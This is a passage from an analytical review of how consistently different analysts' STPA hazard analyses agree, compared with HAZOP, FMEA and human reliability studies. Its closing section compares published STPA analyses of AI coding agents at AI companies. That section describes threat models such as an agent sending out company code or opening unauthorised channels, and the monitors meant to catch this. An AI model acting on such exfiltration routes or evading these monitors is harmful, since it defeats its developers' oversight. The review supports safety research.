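Such omissions can change the scores substantially. Suppose there are 100 possible risks and the expert lists 40. Participants C and D each list 30, of which 15 are on the expert's list, so both have an MCC of 0.13. Reviewers then find that ten of C's false alarms, none of which D listed, are credible and add them to the reference, which now has 50 risks.

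| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D, original reference | 15 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 0.13 |
| C, corrected reference | 25 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 0.44 |
| D, corrected reference | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

C and D looked equally good against the original reference, but C now has a score close to moderate and D does no better than chance. The expert also missed ten of the 50 risks, a hit rate of 80%.

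These figures are invented, and the real effect may be smaller. "Credible" is also a weak test, because it's easier to accept a risk that someone has already written down than to think of it, and reviewers might accept nearly anything that could conceivably happen. In a fairer check, reviewers would rate the participants' extra risks mixed with those that only the expert had listed, without knowing who wrote which. If they rejected many of the expert's risks as well, the reference would include risks that aren't credible as well as omit some that are.

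Validity scores may also depend on who writes the reference. Dallat and Salmon had helped to develop Net-HARMS. This presumably made them skilled users, but it also means the scores partly measure how closely participants followed the developers' own way of applying the method. An expert reference is itself the result of an analysis, so it is subject to the variability that researchers are trying to measure. A second team of experts might have produced a different list and given the same participants different scores.

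The objection also applies to the STPA test's validity scores, since some of the apparent errors may have been real risks that the reference omitted. It doesn't affect the intra-analyst scores, which require no reference. An analyst who lists a risk in one session but not the next is inconsistent whether or not the risk is real.

Comparing analysts' results with an expert reference is less problematic when the task is to sort a given set of items. Salmon, King and colleagues (2023), in *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, trained 67 healthcare practitioners in Queensland to use Net-HARMS and AcciMap, and compared their analyses with "gold standard" ones by experts. The practitioners did poorly at identifying risks in giving patients medication with Net-HARMS. When they used AcciMap on an incident involving medication, they were good at placing causes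 on the right level of the healthcare system and moderately good at identifying the links between causes.

Part of this gap probably arises because thinking of a risk is harder than choosing a level for a cause. The experts' reference answers may also contribute, since an expert listing risks can always miss some, while one assigning a cause to a level may choose the wrong level but can't easily leave out an answer. STPA requires analysts to generate items at every step, so the Net-HARMS result is probably the better guide to how STPA would perform.

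### Tests of STPA since 2022

Later work has not supplied the missing comparison. McCormack and colleagues found that STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC of four methods, whereas in 2022 Hulme and colleagues had found no significant difference between STPA and two of the same methods. But McCormack and colleagues used only one analyst per method, so STPA may have come first because its analyst was the most skilled. The ranking could also change if the same four people repeated the exercise, since analysts' agreement with their own earlier results is only weak to moderate.

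Diemert and Weber describe a study that would measure agreement directly, in which several analysts independently apply STPA to the same system and researchers compare the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios each analyst identifies. They considered such a study beyond the scope of their paper, but they observed that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that this variation significantly affects the outcome.

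No controlled test of STPA from 2023 to 2026 appears to measure agreement between separate human analysts. The comparison by Tetteh and colleagues is similar, but it used language models as the analysts. Earlier experiments, such as one with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), mainly compared STPA with other methods. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem of systems-based methods in general.

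A test to fill this gap would need at least two stages. In one, analysts would draw their own control structures from only a description of the system. In the other, they would all look for unsafe control actions using the same control structure. If agreement were much higher with the shared structure, most of the variability would come from the modelling. If agreement were low in both stages, giving everyone the same diagram would do little to make the results repeatable.

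## Classroom and workplace exercises

In training courses and industry trials, separate groups have applied STPA to the same system and drawn their own control structures, so these exercises are closer to ordinary practice than the controlled tests are. In most of them, though, the organisers only checked whether each group found a known flaw, and no organiser seems to have published a comparison of the groups' full analyses.

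### What it takes to find a hidden flaw

Thomas explains a flaw of this kind in slides from *European STAMP Workshop and Conference (ESWC) 2020* (WMG, University of Warwick, 2020). A cooling system had one sensor each for pressure, flow and temperature, and its controller triggered a shutdown if any of them indicated a loss of cooling. A single faulty sensor could cause a needless shutdown costing about $1 million. For about the same sum, engineers installed a new digital controller with three sensors of each kind. It ignores a sensor whose signal is out of range, but triggers a shutdown if all three sensors of one kind are out of range.

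The flow sensors can read up to 60 gallons per minute. About every nine months, maintenance staff run both pumps together, which pushes the flow above 60. All three sensors then go out of range, and the controller shuts down the system even though it has plenty of cooling and nothing has broken. Another team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts ask what happens if a quantity such as flow is higher or lower than intended. They considered both pumps running at once, but recorded that high flow had no meaningful effect.

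Thomas finds the flaw by starting from an unsafe control action (UCA) in which the controller orders a shutdown when cooling is adequate. He asks what the controller would have to believe to do that, which sensor readings would produce that belief, and what could cause those readings. Almost any team would write down the UCA, because an unnecessary shutdown is one of the losses they are trying to prevent, but tracing it back to the two pumps is hard.

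The marker has to decide how far along this chain a team must get to earn credit. A team might write that the controller could wrongly treat all three flow sensors as faulty, but not notice the pumps. A lenient marker who knows the answer would probably give the team credit, while a strict one would not.

Even with strict marking, two teams can both pass with analyses that have very little in common. Suppose each lists 30 UCAs, and the only one on both lists is the one that leads to the hidden flaw. Both teams found the flaw, so the success rate is 100%, but their any-two agreement is 1/59, or less than 2%. The fact that every team found a known flaw is good evidence that STPA helps people find flaws of that kind, but it doesn't show that the teams produced the same analysis.

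### The exercises at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects to review safety analyses in which companies have used STPA, so in August 2021 it had its own staff try the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes a week of seminars and a week of workshops. The 59 participants included reviewers, inspectors, researchers and managers, and ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years of experience.

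During one seminar, participants worked alone for a limited time on the description of a real control system. The system had flaws that its original designers and reviewers had overlooked, and Thomas revealed them only afterwards. He writes that all participants managed to draw a simple control structure and identify basic UCAs and loss scenarios. He also writes that "the NRC participants" were able to discover real flaws, but does not say whether all of them did or only some.

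For the workshops, the organisers put people into random groups of two to eight and gave them two real systems from the nuclear industry to analyse. Both systems had flaws that professional teams had missed with other methods, and the flaws had led to one or more real events. The groups did not know this, though they may have guessed, since the seminar exercise had ended with a similar revelation. The groups could ask an STPA expert about the process. Every group found real flaws, and according to Thomas, teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

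This is a good result for people with about a week of training, but it is weak evidence of agreement. Thomas gives no agreement scores and doesn't say how many groups there were or how many flaws each found. If all 59 people took part, there could have been between eight and 29 groups. Two groups could also have succeeded on the same system by finding different "real flaws".

It is also unclear whether "consistent" means that larger teams agreed more with each other or that they found the known flaws more dependably. Thomas, a co-developer of STPA, led the study and wrote the report, so scores that others could check would help. The NRC staff were more cautious than Thomas and wrote that they did not have a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA.

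Thomas reports that participants had trouble "keeping the STPA analysis at a high functional level", which he says sometimes happens to beginners who are used to technical detail. This suggests that the groups' models differed, because people who struggle to choose a level of abstraction will probably draw control structures with different amounts of detail. The difficulty did not come up in the later workshop sessions, but readers cannot tell from the published results how much the models still differed at the end.

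### Team size

We can expect larger teams to be more consistent. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of noticing any given hazard, independently of everyone else, and a team keeps every hazard that any member notices. A team of *n* people then finds a given hazard with probability q = 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Two teams of the same size both find it with probability q², and at least one finds it with probability 2q − q². Over a long list of hazards, their any-two agreement will be close to q²/(2q − q²), or q/(2 − q).

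| Team size | Share of hazards each team finds | Any-two agreement between two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% |
| 8 | 94% | 89% |

In this model, larger teams are more consistent in both senses, and most of the gain comes by the time a team has four members. That fits what Thomas observed and the improvement from pooling in the earlier Net-HARMS study.

The real gain is probably smaller, because people's oversights are not independent. Thomas made this point himself about software, in the conference session published as the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022). Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. Thomas said that such teams share assumptions and gaps in experience, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The same should apply to hazard analysts. If nobody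 at an agency would think of a certain hazard, a team of eight will miss it just as a team of two would. The members of an STPA team also work from the same control structure, so if the drawing omits a controller, none of them will examine it.

Larger teams are also more likely to include someone who knows the system. Most of the confusion that Thomas reports was about the technical details of the systems, not about STPA. If a quarter of the participants knew digital control well, 44% of random pairs would include at least one of them, compared with 68% of random teams of four. Larger teams might then do better mostly because they are more likely to include such a person, in which case two well-chosen people could do as well as four chosen at random.

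Having more people doesn't help much if they all run out of ideas. This happened in the workshops of Oscarsson and colleagues, which were about the same size as the groups that did best at the NRC.

### Blind trials in the nuclear industry

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, tested STPA on a hidden flaw some years before the NRC did. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* calls the test a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the methods EPRI compared included STPA, fault trees, HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, analysts ask how each component of a system could fail and what would happen if it did.

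The system in the test pumps cooling water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Steam from the reactor drives a turbine, and a controller adjusts the turbine by opening or closing a valve. In *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, Thomas shows a problem from real operation that involved no component failure, and the part of the STPA that matched it. The unsafe control action (UCA) was that the controller opens the valve further when the turbine is already running too fast. One possible cause listed was that the signal enabling the controller arrives too late, for example because of a misaligned switch on another steam valve.

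None of these accounts gives the number of teams that used STPA. At a 2013 meeting of an NRC advisory committee, one of the engineers presenting EPRI's work said they had examined each method in isolation to see what they could learn from it. That is a reasonable way to explore methods, but it makes the effect of a method hard to separate from the effect of the person using it.

A committee member named Stetkar raised this problem about an FMEA in the same EPRI report. The system had one controller in service and another on standby. The FMEA concluded that a failure of the first would have no effect because the standby would take over. Nobody had asked what would happen if the standby had failed too. Stetkar said this was perhaps a limitation of the person doing the FMEA and not of FMEA itself. If so, when a single STPA finds a hidden flaw, that may also be due to the analyst. Clark (2019)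 reports that one conclusion of EPRI's research was that no single method could deal with the complexity of digital hazards.

At the 2022 NRC session, Thomas said that later blind trials at several nuclear utilities had used independent teams in different locations and from different backgrounds, and that every team had identified the exact errors that earlier reviews had missed. This is stronger evidence than the EPRI test, since it is unlikely that every team had an unusually gifted analyst. However, it comes from a brief oral summary by a developer of the method, who gave no count of the teams and no agreement scores.

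The number of teams matters even for the narrow question of whether STPA users will find a given flaw. If five teams out of five find it, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. If 20 out of 20 find it, the rate would be at least 86% at the same confidence level. Both figures apply only to that flaw. The flaws in these trials were known because they had already caused trouble in operation, and it is hard to say whether they were easier or harder to find than the average hazard.

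Thomas offered the trials as an answer to how a reviewer can tell whether an STPA was done correctly, which seems to claim too much. The organisers of a trial can check a team's results against a flaw they know about, but a reviewer of a new design's STPA has no such flaw to check against. The reviewer can also infer little about what this team left out from the fact that other teams found other flaws.

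EPRI has since tested a larger set of engineering procedures, some of which build on STPA. Gibson (2022), in *Risk Informed Design*, describes a pilot at the power company Constellation and a simulated design change at a power plant, on which a diverse group of participants worked over three months. He doesn't give the number of teams. The simulated change tested several procedures together, so STPA's contribution would be hard to isolate even with full results.

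Two other industry cases could have produced a direct comparison. One is at NuScale, which designs small reactors and had used STPA on its reactor protection system. Paul Butchart, an engineer there, told the 2022 NRC session that an independent group within the company was doing its own hazard analysis of the same system. He had been kept out of that analysis and had not seen its results, but he believed that independent groups would get similar ones. If the second group also used STPA, we could learn more about how much results vary between analysts from comparing the two analyses than from all the blind trials.

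The other is a case study that the NRC ran in 2023 on a digital protection system, using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports that two teams took part over five months. Only one team analysed the system, with a facilitator's help, while the other learned the basics of STPA and observed, so there is no second analysis to compare with the first. Gutierrez and colleagues concluded that group work was more effective than individual work but gave no measurements.

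The case study does show one way two teams could have diverged. The documentation was extensive but did not give reasons for some of the operators' actions. In one cell of the UCA table, a team member wrote that the operator "presumably" makes certain checks at some point before increasing power, and that the team had not yet found these checks in the documentation. Another team might have assumed something else or left the cell blank.

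### The Stuttgart experiment

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system). For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method and then two hours to identify software safety requirements.

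Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total for all three, and coverage as the share of the different types of requirement found with a method. STPA had an average recall of 0.443, compared with 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault trees. It also had the highest coverage but took the most time.

They give standard deviations as well, which look at first like the spread between participants. But the members of each group merged their individual lists into one report, and only one group used STPA on each system. The STPA figures therefore come from three reports. With only three values, the mean, median and standard deviation are enough to work out what they were:

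| STPA results | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | The three reports (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.455 | 0.038 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.47 |
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 115 | 4.04 | 112, 115, 120 |

The three recall values are close together, but this does not mean that the groups agreed. Each group analysed a different system, so no two STPA lists can be compared item by item. A difference between two of the values could come from the people or from the system, and these effects cannot be separated in this design. The time limit may also have made the groups look more alike than they were, since all three used nearly all of their 120 minutes.

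Another problem with recall is that the averages for the three methods add up to exactly 1. The sum would be greater than 1 if two groups had written the same requirement and it had counted only once in the total. So either no requirement for a system appeared in more than one group's report, or duplicates counted separately, which seems more likely. In both cases, recall is just a method's share of all the requirements that the groups wrote down, so a recall of 0.443 doesn't mean that STPA users found 44% of the requirements there were to find.

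Abdulkhaleq and Wagner analysed only the merged reports, but the individual lists would have been far more useful for measuring variability. The seven people in each group make 21 pairs, so the three groups would have provided 63 comparisons between people using STPA on the same system. The lists would not have been fully independent, because the members of a group worked in the same room, but they would have given at least a rough idea of how much people differ.

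They report differences between individuals only in the students' opinions. After using STPA, students rated 12 statements about it on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Every statement had at least one student who strongly agreed, and ten of the 12 also had at least one who disagreed. Ratings of the statement that they had never been confused while using STPA ranged from 1 to 5, with a median of 3. People who differ this much in how well they think they followed a method may well differ in their results too, but the questionnaire can't confirm this.

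### Comparing control structures in class

*STPA Tutorial* (2016), from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), was presented at a European STPA workshop and focused on differences between control structures. Participants worked on a railway crossing with gates on both sides. The instructors fixed the system boundary, accidents and hazards in advance, then handed out several different control structures. Each group had about 35 minutes to discuss the differences, draw its own version and use it to look for UCAs.

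The instructors' material shows how the drawings could differ. One diagram shows the crossing's users, including the train driver, pedestrians and car drivers. Another shows the system's parts, including the sensors, gates and railway control centre, but none of these people. A group that started from the second diagram could easily leave out the train driver, even with the same boundary and hazards as everyone else.

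ZHAW's slides nevertheless call STPA "robust" and say it is hard to miss something, because anything left out of the control structure will show up later in the control loops. This is partly true, since an analyst who forgets a sensor will probably notice when asking where the controller gets its information. The argument is weaker for a person or organisation that sends no signal to anything in the drawing. In the earlier train door example, nothing in the supplier's model pointed to the dispatcher.

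The tutorial's instructors planned to collect the groups' work, so they could have tested the claim by listing what each group left out of its drawing and checking how much of it later appeared in the analysis. However, the slides contain no results from the groups, and there seems to be no published classroom exercise that scores how well groups' control structures agree.

### STPA outside the classroom

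Everyone in these exercises analysed a fixed description of a system, but in a real project the system often changes during the analysis. Oscarsson and colleagues write that their design for the driving module changed several times while they were drawing the control structure, because the drawing exposed flaws that the developers then fixed. A second team starting from the same initial design might have prompted different changes, and after a few weeks the two teams would have been analysing different systems. Differences between their final reports would then reflect the designs as well as the analysts.

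Participants in the exercises also had training, and those at the NRC had an expert on hand. Teams at work may not have either. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the results its sponsors expected. The team, which they describe as talented and experienced, had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator.

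The auditors scored the work on 70 items from an industry standard for STPA. They rated 57 items as not addressed, ten as partly addressed and one as mostly addressed. None was fully addressed, and two did not apply. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Even so, Thomas and Young found that the team had used the vocabulary of STPA without carrying out most of the activities that the standard requires.

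They blame the lack of training, facilitation and planning. This is plausible, but there was no comparable team that had these things, so the audit can't show how much each mattered. The team's skipped steps also make it harder to measure variability in the workplace. If its results differed from those of a team that had followed every step, much of the difference would come from one team not having done a full STPA. A low agreement score would then be weak evidence of how much results vary among people who do follow the method.

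## Benchmarks of other hazard and risk analysis methods

Low agreement between STPA teams is a reason to prefer an older method only if teams using that method agree more. Researchers have compared separate teams' results item by item for several older methods, but nobody seems to have done this for human STPA teams. Agreement in these studies varies greatly, even between two studies of the same method.

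### Two hazard logs for one defence system

*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports the comparison closest to ordinary industrial work. Two companies were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, employed experienced safety engineers, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). Both used HAZOP together with checklists and their experience of similar projects, and each kept a log of the hazards it found. An independent safety auditor matched the two logs halfway through this phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, matched them again at the end.

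Halfway through, the two companies' logs contained 45 and 33 hazards, excluding those of some optional features that the customer later dropped. They had 22 hazards in common, an any-two agreement of 39% (22/56). By the end, the logs contained 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, and agreement had risen to 76% (35/46). The hazards that only one company listed were familiar ones. For example, one company missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation.

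Caseley and colleagues suggest that agreement rose because the analyses matured, which is plausible, but the change of auditor may also have contributed. One company listed only "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, and two auditors could easily count such a case differently. The companies were also designing different equipment, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the designs rather than the analysts.

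The companies agreed less about the severity of the shared hazards. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35, and in two cases one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". The auditors followed up and found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as one design using more toxic materials.

Evidence on HAZOP alone is thin. Caseley and colleagues cite three experiments by Suokas, only one of which reached 100% reliability for the hazards identified. Reliability fell to as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations that could lead to an accident and the standing conditions that make one more likely. These percentages are detection rates, which overstate agreement between teams. For example, the two defence companies' final detection rates were 87% and 89%, but their any-two agreement was 76%.

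### Hospital teams using FMEA

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams of seven hospital staff separately analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Both teams had the same ground rules, start point and end point, but each drew its own map of the steps in between.

The two teams' process maps were similar. One had eight main steps and the other ten, and both covered prescribing the drug, giving it and monitoring the patient. Each team then listed 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 were common to both. Shebl reports this as 17% of 100 failures. Counting each shared failure once leaves 83, so the any-two agreement is 17/83, or about 20%.

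Some of the differences resulted from who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two separate pharmacy reviews.

The teams differed even more on priorities. In this form of FMEA, analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a score. The teams did not give the same score to any of the 17 shared failures, and their top five failures did not overlap. If the hospital had acted on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have acted on three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

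Two teams that agree can still overlook the same problem. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types that the teams had identified. Neither team had listed doses that patients never received, which accounted for seven of the other nine incidents and were the most common type in the reports.

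A similar exercise in Sri Lanka produced much higher agreement. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how their hospital dispenses medicines to outpatients. They report that 69 of 90 failures were common to both teams, but this can't be reconciled with their itemised list, which has 24 common failures, ten from one team only and eight from the other. The list gives an any-two agreement of 24/42, or 57%.

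These teams agreed more than the British ones, possibly because everyone was a pharmacist in the same department, all had attended a workshop on medication safety a few months earlier, and one researcher facilitated every meeting. The facilitator may have helped both teams apply the method in the same way or carried ideas from one team to the other. Their priorities still differed. Only four of the 24 shared failures received the same score from both teams.

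### A shared diagram

Teams given the same diagram can still disagree. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They gave the same diagram of the service's tasks to two groups of five with the same mix of professions. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA (HFMEA) and found 72 risks. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong, and found 61.

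About 16 risks matched fully. This gives an any-two agreement of roughly 14%, or 28% if partial matches count as full ones. None of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the other list. The two researchers who matched the risks found it hard, and their first independent attempts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48).

The study can't show how much of the difference came from the people, because the groups used different methods and the HFMEA session lasted six hours and the SWIFT session two. But the groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram, so agreement can be low even when analysts work from the same model.

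### Separating the analyst from the method

A study needs at least two teams per method to separate the effect of the analyst from the effect of the method. Suppose two teams use one method to estimate how often operators will fail at a task, and get 1% and 2%. Two other teams use a second method and get 10% and 20%. Teams using the same method differ by a factor of two, while the methods differ by a factor of ten. If only the first and last teams had taken part, their estimates would have differed by a factor of twenty, and there would be no way to tell how much of that came from the method and how much from the analysts.

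A large international study of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at safety-critical tasks, had this problem because only one of its methods had two teams. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, describe a follow-up designed to avoid it. Nine teams analysed accident scenarios at a US nuclear power plant using four methods, with at least two teams per method. Four crews of licensed operators then responded to the same scenarios in the plant's training simulator. The assessors summarised the teams' predictions before learning how the crews had done.

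*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that, for most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. One of the larger gaps arose because a team misunderstood the definition of the task. Teams using the SPAR-H method were less consistent than the rest. A major source of variation was how analysts chose to apply a method where its guidance was vague or offered options. For example, some analysts assumed that operators would notice and correct their own mistakes, while others left this out to be cautious.

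A weakness of the design is that no team used more than one method. If two pessimistic teams happened to receive the same method, the method would look pessimistic, which could easily happen with only two or three teams per method.

Forester and colleagues also found several cases in which teams reached similar probabilities for significantly different reasons. The same could happen in STPA if two teams identify the same unsafe control action but explain it with different loss scenarios. Their tables of unsafe control actions would match, but they would recommend different design changes.

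Benchmarks of chemical plants show a far wider spread. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) summarises European benchmarks, including the ASSURANCE project. Teams received the same data and estimated the likelihood of the same event, such as a gas release that kills members of the public. Their estimates commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and some differed by six. At six orders, one team would expect the accident once in 100 years and another once in 100 million years. But the teams could choose their own methods, so these differences combine the two effects that the US study tried to separate.

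The US study and the chemical benchmarks provide little evidence on whether analysts find the same hazards, because the organisers specified the events and the teams estimated their probability. STPA has no such estimation step, but a company that ranks its STPA scenarios by likelihood or severity adds one and should expect similar disagreements about the ranking.

### Whether STPA varies more

The studies that compared lists of hazards or failures can be set side by side:

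| Study | Method | Diagram or model | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseley and colleagues, halfway | HAZOP, checklists and experience | Different designs | 39% |
| Caseley and colleagues, end | HAZOP, checklists and experience | Different designs | 76% |
| Shebl | FMEA | Each team drew its own | 20% |
| Anjalee and colleagues | FMEA | Each team drew its own | 57% |
| Potts and colleagues | HFMEA against SWIFT | Same for both teams | 14–28% |

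There is no STPA figure to include in this table. The nearest is the 65% overlap between two STAMP studies of the *Sewol* sinking, which is within the range of the other methods. There is therefore no good evidence that STPA results vary either more or less than HAZOP or FMEA results. A single new figure for STPA wouldn't settle this, because two studies of FMEA alone gave 20% and 57%. To compare the methods, researchers would have to assign several teams to each one and have all of them analyse the same system, as in the US study.

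There is still a reason to expect STPA results to vary more between analysts. In engineering, FMEA usually starts from a list of parts and HAZOP from a diagram of the plant. Two analysts who receive the same list will at least consider the same parts. STPA analysts draw their own model, so they can disagree about what to examine as well as what could go wrong with it.

This contrast is weaker in healthcare. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 of 62 published analyses used a form of FMEA in which analysts begin by mapping the process themselves. Shebl's teams did this too, and most of their disagreement came later, when they had to think of failures. But mapping the process was easier than drawing a control structure, because they were describing a sequence of work they knew, and someone else had set its start and end. An STPA analyst also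 has to decide who has authority over whom and how far up the organisation to go. If STPA teams vary as much as FMEA teams when they search for problems, and vary more in their models, their results will probably agree less.

However, a diagram supplied in advance can hide a disagreement about scope without resolving it. The task diagram in the warfarin study covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients passed between services. Both workshops largely missed these risks, which Potts and colleagues attribute to the diagram's scope. The person who drew it had made the same kind of choice as the train door supplier in the earlier example, and both groups worked within that choice. Some of the extra variation in STPA may therefore arise because its analysts make choices that, in other methods, the person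 preparing the parts list or plant diagram has already made.

STPA's explicit model may also make disagreements easier to locate. Recorded decision paths did this in a test of IDHEAS, a human reliability method that the NRC and EPRI developed partly to reduce differences between analysts. *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) compared five teams' estimates for five tasks. The estimates still differed by about one order of magnitude for three tasks, two orders for another and three for the last. But each team had to record its path through a set of decision trees, so the researchers could often find where the teams' analyses diverged. On one task, all five teams agreed on the main way operators would fail, and the tenfold difference came from choosing neighbouring branches of the same tree. On another, one team had counted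 the same missing cue twice.

A control structure provides a similar record. Anyone who compares the two train door models can see that only one has a dispatcher, and can ask why. If one team gives an FMEA score of 168 and another gives 576, a reader can't trace the difference to a specific choice unless the teams also wrote down their reasons. The control structure is less useful as a record for loss scenarios, which depend more on brainstorming. It also helps only if there is a second analysis to compare, and most projects pay for just one.

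## Published STPA analyses of AI systems compared

A system usually gets only one STPA, but since 2025 researchers outside AI companies have published two on these companies' use of their own AI agents to work on their own code. Outside researchers have also published several STPAs of other AI systems in that time. Nobody planned the two analyses of company agents as a comparison, and they differ in purpose as well as authorship, but they still show how far apart two defensible models of an AI developer can be.

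### What the analyses cover

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines the threat that a language model running research experiments on a company's valuable code would send that code out of the company. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch comes from AI control, a field in which researchers design safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to cause harm. In a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius explains that he first drew the boundary around the company and then mapped the people, teams and programs inside it.

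In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied a similar case, an AI agent that writes code for a generic developer. They were concerned with loss of control, by which they mean that people can no longer check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, had the broader aim of producing a list of prompts to help analysts of any AI system think of how people could lose control of it. They built the list around a single loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots in chat messages.

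Two newer papers deal with smaller systems. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. They identified what each stakeholder group values, turned those values into losses, and derived requirements without drawing a control structure. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own STPA software. Mylius cites earlier work, including case studies of narrow AI systems by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, and Ayvali's analysis of the AI development process.

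| Analysis | Boundary | Losses / hazards | Controllers | Control actions | UCAs | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | AI company, without the internet | 6 / 18 | Up to 12 | At least 24 | 15 shown, total not stated | One safety case sketch |
| Carlucci and colleagues | AI developer as an organisation | 6 / 8 | 3 | 7 | 22 | Developers' safety policies and reports, laws, AI control research |
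| Barrett and colleagues | Chat monitoring at an intelligence agency | 1 / 1 | 1 (human operators) | 5 listed | 4 | Invented scenario |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar agent and the people it affects | 2 examples / none listed | None drawn | None listed (3 tools) | None | Invented scenario |
| Tetteh and colleagues | STPA software and the engineer who runs it | 13 / 15 in one run | 5 in the researchers' outline | 12 to 62 | 48 to 248 | The software's description |

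Some of these figures depend on how the reader counts. Mylius lists 14 entities, but the internet is outside his boundary and one team works only before deployment. The remaining 12 include a file store, which controls very little. He numbers his control actions up to 24 and says he found several UCAs for each. If the numbering has no gaps, he has at least 48 UCAs, more than twice as many as Carlucci and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues list five ways the operators can adjust the agent, but three of their four UCAs involve taking the agent out of service or putting it back, which is not among the five.

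The two analyses of AI developers are the most similar pair. Each lists six losses, and both include intellectual property, reputation, money and legal compliance. Mylius adds research productivity and operational capacity. Carlucci and colleagues add the company's ethical standards and safety policies, and human control over its infrastructure and code. The two lists share four of eight distinct losses, an any-two agreement of 50%. A more generous reader might also match "operational capacity" with control over infrastructure, since Mylius's example is a compromised internal file network. Agreement would then be 5/7, or 71%.

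The hazards look less alike. The four that Mylius prints are things the agent does, such as sending sensitive data to outsiders or creating an unauthorised communication channel. The eight that Carlucci and colleagues list are conditions of the company, such as safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, or an agent that works faster than its overseers can react. None of Mylius's four has a direct counterpart among these eight. The difference may be mostly one of level, because an agent with more permissions than it needs (a hazard for Carlucci and colleagues) can send data out (a hazard for Mylius).

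The same event can also appear under different controllers. Mylius lists a UCA in which the agent keeps access to data for longer than its task requires. The closest entry in Carlucci and colleagues' table is that the engineer doesn't change the agent's permissions when they exceed what the task requires. Mylius treats the problem as an action of the agent that lasts too long, while Carlucci and colleagues treat it as an action that the engineer fails to take, so anyone comparing the two tables cell by cell would find no match.

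### Two models of the same oversight

Both analyses include people and programs that watch the agent and can intervene. Mylius divides this work among several controllers, while Carlucci and colleagues assign nearly all of it to one, which they call Safety and Security Oversight.

| Task | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's work | A weaker but trusted model, a second copy of the agent, and a human auditor | Part of the oversight box |
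| Send suspicious work to a person | Routing software | Part of the oversight box |
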